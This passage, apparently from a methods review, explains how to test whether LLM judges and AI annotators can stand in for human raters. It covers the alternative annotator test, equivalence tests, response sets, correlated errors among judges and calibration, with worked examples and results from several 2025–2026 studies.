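Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this standard into a procedure. It requires at least three human annotators, who usually label 50 to 100 items each:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the person left out.
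3. Let $\rho^f$ be the proportion of items on which the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and $\rho^h$ the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper and faster.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

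Suppose Maria, Lee and the model label a comment derogatory, and Tom labels it harmless. When Tom is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators and Tom matches neither, so the model does better. When Maria is left out, she and the model both match Lee but not Tom, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They applied the test to six models, all now old, on ten datasets. These are the results when the prompts contained no examples:

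| Task | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Give the star rating of a restaurant review | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Judge the sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Identify how climate articles frame the issue | Trained workers | 5 of 6 |
| Score features of skin lesions in images | Trained workers | 2 of 4 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | Trained workers | 2 of 6 |
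| Name the relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Assess emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Describe abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Choose the better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Rate summaries of news articles | Experts | 0 of 6 |

When the prompt included four examples, two models also passed on the summaries.

Which models pass depends largely on the allowance. When it was below 0.05, the models failed on every dataset except the star ratings, and when it was above 0.3, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset. Passing therefore means that a model is worse than a person by no more than the allowance the researcher chose.

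A model can also pass by giving the most common answer. The experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency with the source article. Mistral 7B also gave mostly top marks and passed on that criterion, although its ratings of the summaries overall had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer marks more weight in such cases.

Two systems can both pass and still interpret the task differently. Suppose people's answers on 20 open comments are random, with yes and no equally likely, while system A always answers yes and system B always answers no. Each system matches the remaining annotators as often as the person it replaces does, so both could pass despite disagreeing on all 20 comments.

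### Testing whether a model and a person are equivalent

A researcher can't show that a model judges as people do just by failing to find a difference. Suppose the measured gap between the model's judgments and people's is 0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. The gap is not significant, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.07. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.025 requires significant evidence both that the gap is below 0.025 and that it is above −0.025. These data would fail the test because they are too imprecise.

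He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, built an equivalence test on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed in a group ($D_o$) with the disagreement expected by chance ($D_e$):

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

They calculated alpha for a group of people, then replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini and recalculated it. To set the margin, they measured how much alpha differed between two separate groups of people who had labelled the same items, and took a fraction of that difference. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels:

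| | Margin | Alpha, people only | One person replaced by the model | One person replaced by random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of films | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| Truth of politicians' statements | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

The model passed the test on films (p = 0.004) but failed it on politicians' statements (p = 0.155), although its alpha was almost the same as the people's on both. He et al. attribute the difference to the tasks. Film ratings mostly follow shared opinions that a model can learn in training, while checking facts requires knowledge and evidence. On the political statements, the model also avoided "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale.

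That explanation is plausible, but the second result is weak evidence for it because the test could hardly distinguish a person from random labels. The 43 people in that group barely agreed beyond chance, so replacing one of them with random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well within the margin. The random labels came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the model did. The margin was also very uncertain, at 0.034 ± 0.030.

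The film result is more convincing, because random labels lowered alpha by more than the margin and clearly failed. But the p-values in both cases are hard to interpret, because the calculation treats every random resample as a new observation. Drawing more resamples can therefore lower the p-value without any new ratings.

### When annotators may give only one answer

Both tests use one answer per person per item, which hides whether the person also found another answer acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge model.

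Suppose people rate both "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for 20 comments, but pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. Judge A also rates both as reasonable but picks "toxic". Judge B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. If everyone must give one label, B matches people on all 20 comments and A on none. Now suppose a website removes every comment that could reasonably count as toxic, and everyone gives all the labels they rate as reasonable. The website would remove all 20 comments if it used the people's labels or A's, but would keep them if it used B's.

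Guerdan and colleagues call the first format forced choice and the second a response set. They prove that forced-choice answers do not determine the response sets unless the instructions say what to choose when several answers are reasonable. One solution is to add a "maybe" option for exactly those cases.

Guerdan and colleagues compared forced-choice ratings with response sets on 11 rating tasks. In their published results, which cover nine models, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxicity task by forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first by response sets.

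The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets in these experiments by assuming various probabilities that a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments therefore show that reversals can happen under those assumptions, but they don't measure how often reversals happen in practice.

The models' response sets were real, though, and differed considerably. When a judge rated a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. Two systems can therefore give the same answer when forced to choose one, even if one would accept only that answer and the other would also accept a different one. Asking each system for every answer it considers reasonable would reveal this difference.

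If a dataset contains only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items and using them to estimate the response sets for the rest. In their simulations, this worked almost as well as having complete response sets.

### What twenty AI annotators had in common

Comparing the systems with people can also reveal biases the systems share, which comparing them only with one another cannot. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, repeated part of an earlier study in which people coded YouTube replies to satirical and ordinary news videos. They used four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B, and a large and a small Llama) with five prompts each, making 20 AI annotators. One prompt was the original coding instructions, three were rewordings of those instructions, and the fifth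 came from a different study. The annotators coded several concepts, but the published results mainly cover rationality, roughly whether a reply gives reasons.

Nearly all of the 20 AI annotators agreed with the human coders on 84% or 85% of the 2,459 replies, yet all but four labelled a significantly different share of replies as rational than the coders did. The human labels showed no significant link between satire and rationality, but all 20 AI annotators found more rational replies under satirical videos. For most of them, the correlation differed significantly from the correlation in the human labels.

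To find out whether these departures from the human labels were random, Stolwijk and colleagues simulated four sets of 20 annotators with 85% accuracy:

- The first set started from the human labels and changed a random 15%.
- The second did the same, but left alone the "easy" replies, the 20% or so on which all 20 AI annotators had matched the human coders.
- The third started from the AI annotators' most common label for each reply and changed it at random.
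- The fourth also started from the most common AI label, but left the easy replies alone.

The first set of simulated annotators was a poor match for the real ones. If each annotator independently agrees with the human label 85% of the time, all 20 will agree with it on about 4% of replies, compared with 20% for the real annotators. At least 13 of the 20 simulated annotators matched the human label on nearly every reply, but at least 13 of the real ones did so on only about 80%. The fourth set fitted best. Stolwijk and colleagues conclude that the AI annotators share a core set of disagreements with the human coders and that, outside the easy replies, they agree more with one another than with people.

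However, the 20 annotators come from only four models, and some of the prompts differ only in punctuation. Two runs of GPT-4o with almost the same prompt will make many of the same errors, so part of the common core may come from each model repeating its own errors. Simulating four groups of related annotators would have been a fairer comparison. The satire result is better evidence that the bias is shared across models, because all four erred in the same direction.

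Choosing the best annotator by its F1 score did not help. F1 combines precision (the share of replies labelled rational that are rational according to the human coders) with recall (the share of rational replies that the annotator finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Stolwijk and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for "rational" and "not rational". Across all the concepts, this average did not correlate significantly with the size of the bias. For rationality alone, annotators with higher F1 scores had larger biases.

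This is possible because F1 depends on the number of errors, regardless of which group they fall in. Suppose 100 replies to satire and 100 replies to ordinary news are rational. Annotator A misses 30 of them in each group and wrongly labels 30 other replies rational in each. Annotator B finds all 100 under satire and wrongly adds 40, but under ordinary news it misses 40 and adds none. For the "rational" label, A has an F1 of 0.7 and B has 0.8. But A counts 100 rational replies in each group, while B counts 140 under satire and 60 under ordinary news. Anyone who chose B for its better score would report a large difference between satire and ordinary news that doesn't exist.

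### Shared errors across model families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured shared errors more directly, by examining how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Averaged over pairs of models, the rate was 42% in a collection of 349 models and 60% in another of 71, at least about double what chance would produce. The rate was higher for more accurate models, so agreement between the strongest systems may be the most misleading.

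Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority's answer served as the reference. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the votes of $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

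independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On two other datasets, the nine judges were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, and 290 of those answers (90.9%) matched the human majority. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 99.99%. So unanimous agreement was good evidence, but much weaker than nine independent votes would have been. A majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of the items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%), and on the other two datasets the best judge was clearly ahead. Dawid and Skene's method of weighting the judges hardly helped, because it assumes independent errors.

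Some items are hard, and that alone would make the judges' errors coincide. To account for this, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them. With three groups, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. With finer groups, it explained more, but never more than about a third.

Using judges from different families is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families did not by itself make the judges' errors independent when they shared a prompt. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the benefit can be small even when it is real. If two systems wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$,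 then both accept a false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two systems each accept 30% of false claims. If replacing one of them lowers the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of false claims that both accept falls from about 17% to 14%. If the replacement is slightly less accurate and accepts 35% of false claims, that share is about 16%.

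The correlations in this example come from an experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, who trained simple programs to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of program, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

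They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. Each system separately judges two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both systems accept both claims, they certainly share an error. Of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, up to 37% were false, and this check could show without labels that at least 11% were. It misses a shared error if both systems accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one. Like Corrada-Emmanuel's alarm, it can't prove an error where both answers are defensible.

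### Common error or common reading

These studies count any departure from the reference as an error, but several systems may depart from it because they read the task the same way. When all nine of Kohli's judges missed the human majority's answer, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although the majority chose that answer for only 16.5% of items. The models may misjudge such sentences, or they may understand "contradiction" more broadly than the annotators did. Adding a definition to the instructions, as Wang and Song did for hate speech, could help show which explanation is right.

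The reference itself may occasionally be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a GPQA science question whose listed answer is B, but all four tested models answered D. The models could share a misconception or the answer key could contain an error, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

For anyone comparing two systems, close agreement is therefore weak evidence that both have understood the task as intended.

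### One calibration for two systems

Human labels can also help to correct a judge model's scores. In calibration, people label a sample of answers, and researchers use these labels to estimate how often the judge errs. Suppose the judge passes a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. As in Vossler and colleagues' pass/fail case, it then passes a share $p = f + (t-f)\,\pi$ of a system's answers if a share $\pi$ is right. Solving for $\pi$ gives the corrected score:

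$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

Calibrating the judge on only one system's answers reduces labeling costs, but the resulting correction is valid for both systems only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose system A is right 70% of the time and system B 65%. The judge passes 90% of right answers from either system, but passes 30% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's. It therefore passes 72% of A's answers and 79.5% of B's. A correction based on A's answers gives A its true score of 70% but gives B 82.5%. B is actually five points behind A, but it appears 7.5 points ahead in the raw scores and 12.5 points ahead after the correction.

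Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to MMLU Pro questions, for which the correct answers are known. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared calibration | Separate calibration (PPI++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
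| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | 14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | 13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma was ahead, but shared calibration put it far behind, with 95% confidence intervals entirely below zero. The last column uses PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled answers of each system and uses the judge's scores only to refine the estimate. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but made its lead much too large. Applying the formula above separately to each system gave intervals too wide to be useful.

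Researchers could have anticipated the problem in biology by estimating $J$ for each system. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for both systems and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. This check can still miss the problem. In mathematics, the two values did not differ significantly, but shared calibration showed a clear lead for Qwen even though the systems were practically equal.

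MMLU Pro questions have accepted answers, so calibration on them is meant to make the judge's scores more accurate. On a contested task, calibration can only move the scores closer to the judgments of the people who supplied the labels.

### Which people should be the reference

People share biases too. By Kohli's measure, the human annotators' votes on the three datasets were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, more than the models' votes but well short of full independence. The common core that Stolwijk and colleagues found could also come from the human coders. If the original coders had a narrow idea of what counts as rational, 20 AI annotators with a more ordinary idea would appear to share a bias. Stolwijk and colleagues argue that noise in the human labels can't explain their results, but that doesn't rule out a consistent bias among the coders.

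Calderon and colleagues recommend using experts wherever possible. That makes sense for skin lesions, where training improves a person's judgment, but it is less clear who counts as an expert on whether a comment is derogatory. They note that the person who recognises hate speech is often a single annotator from an under-represented group, whom the majority outvotes. Their standard test works against that person, because a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the highest possible score. They propose a variant that gives minority opinions more weight, but someone has to decide which minorities get more weight and how much.

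Merging judgments from different groups of people can also hide differences between the systems. If system A reads "Cheesehead" as American football fans do and system B reads it as Dutch people may, each will match half of a panel drawn equally from both countries. Both systems will then appear to match human judgment equally poorly. Separate results for each country would show that each system matches one group almost perfectly.

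People can judge the same responses differently depending on how they are asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses, both by rating each response separately and by choosing the better of the two. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, though most of the mismatches involved a tie. The items on which students strongly disagreed with one another were also mostly different in the two formats. Language models agreed with one another more than the students did, but which items looked ambiguous depended on the annotators as well as the format. A system may therefore seem closer to the same group of people when it rates single responses than when it compares pairs.
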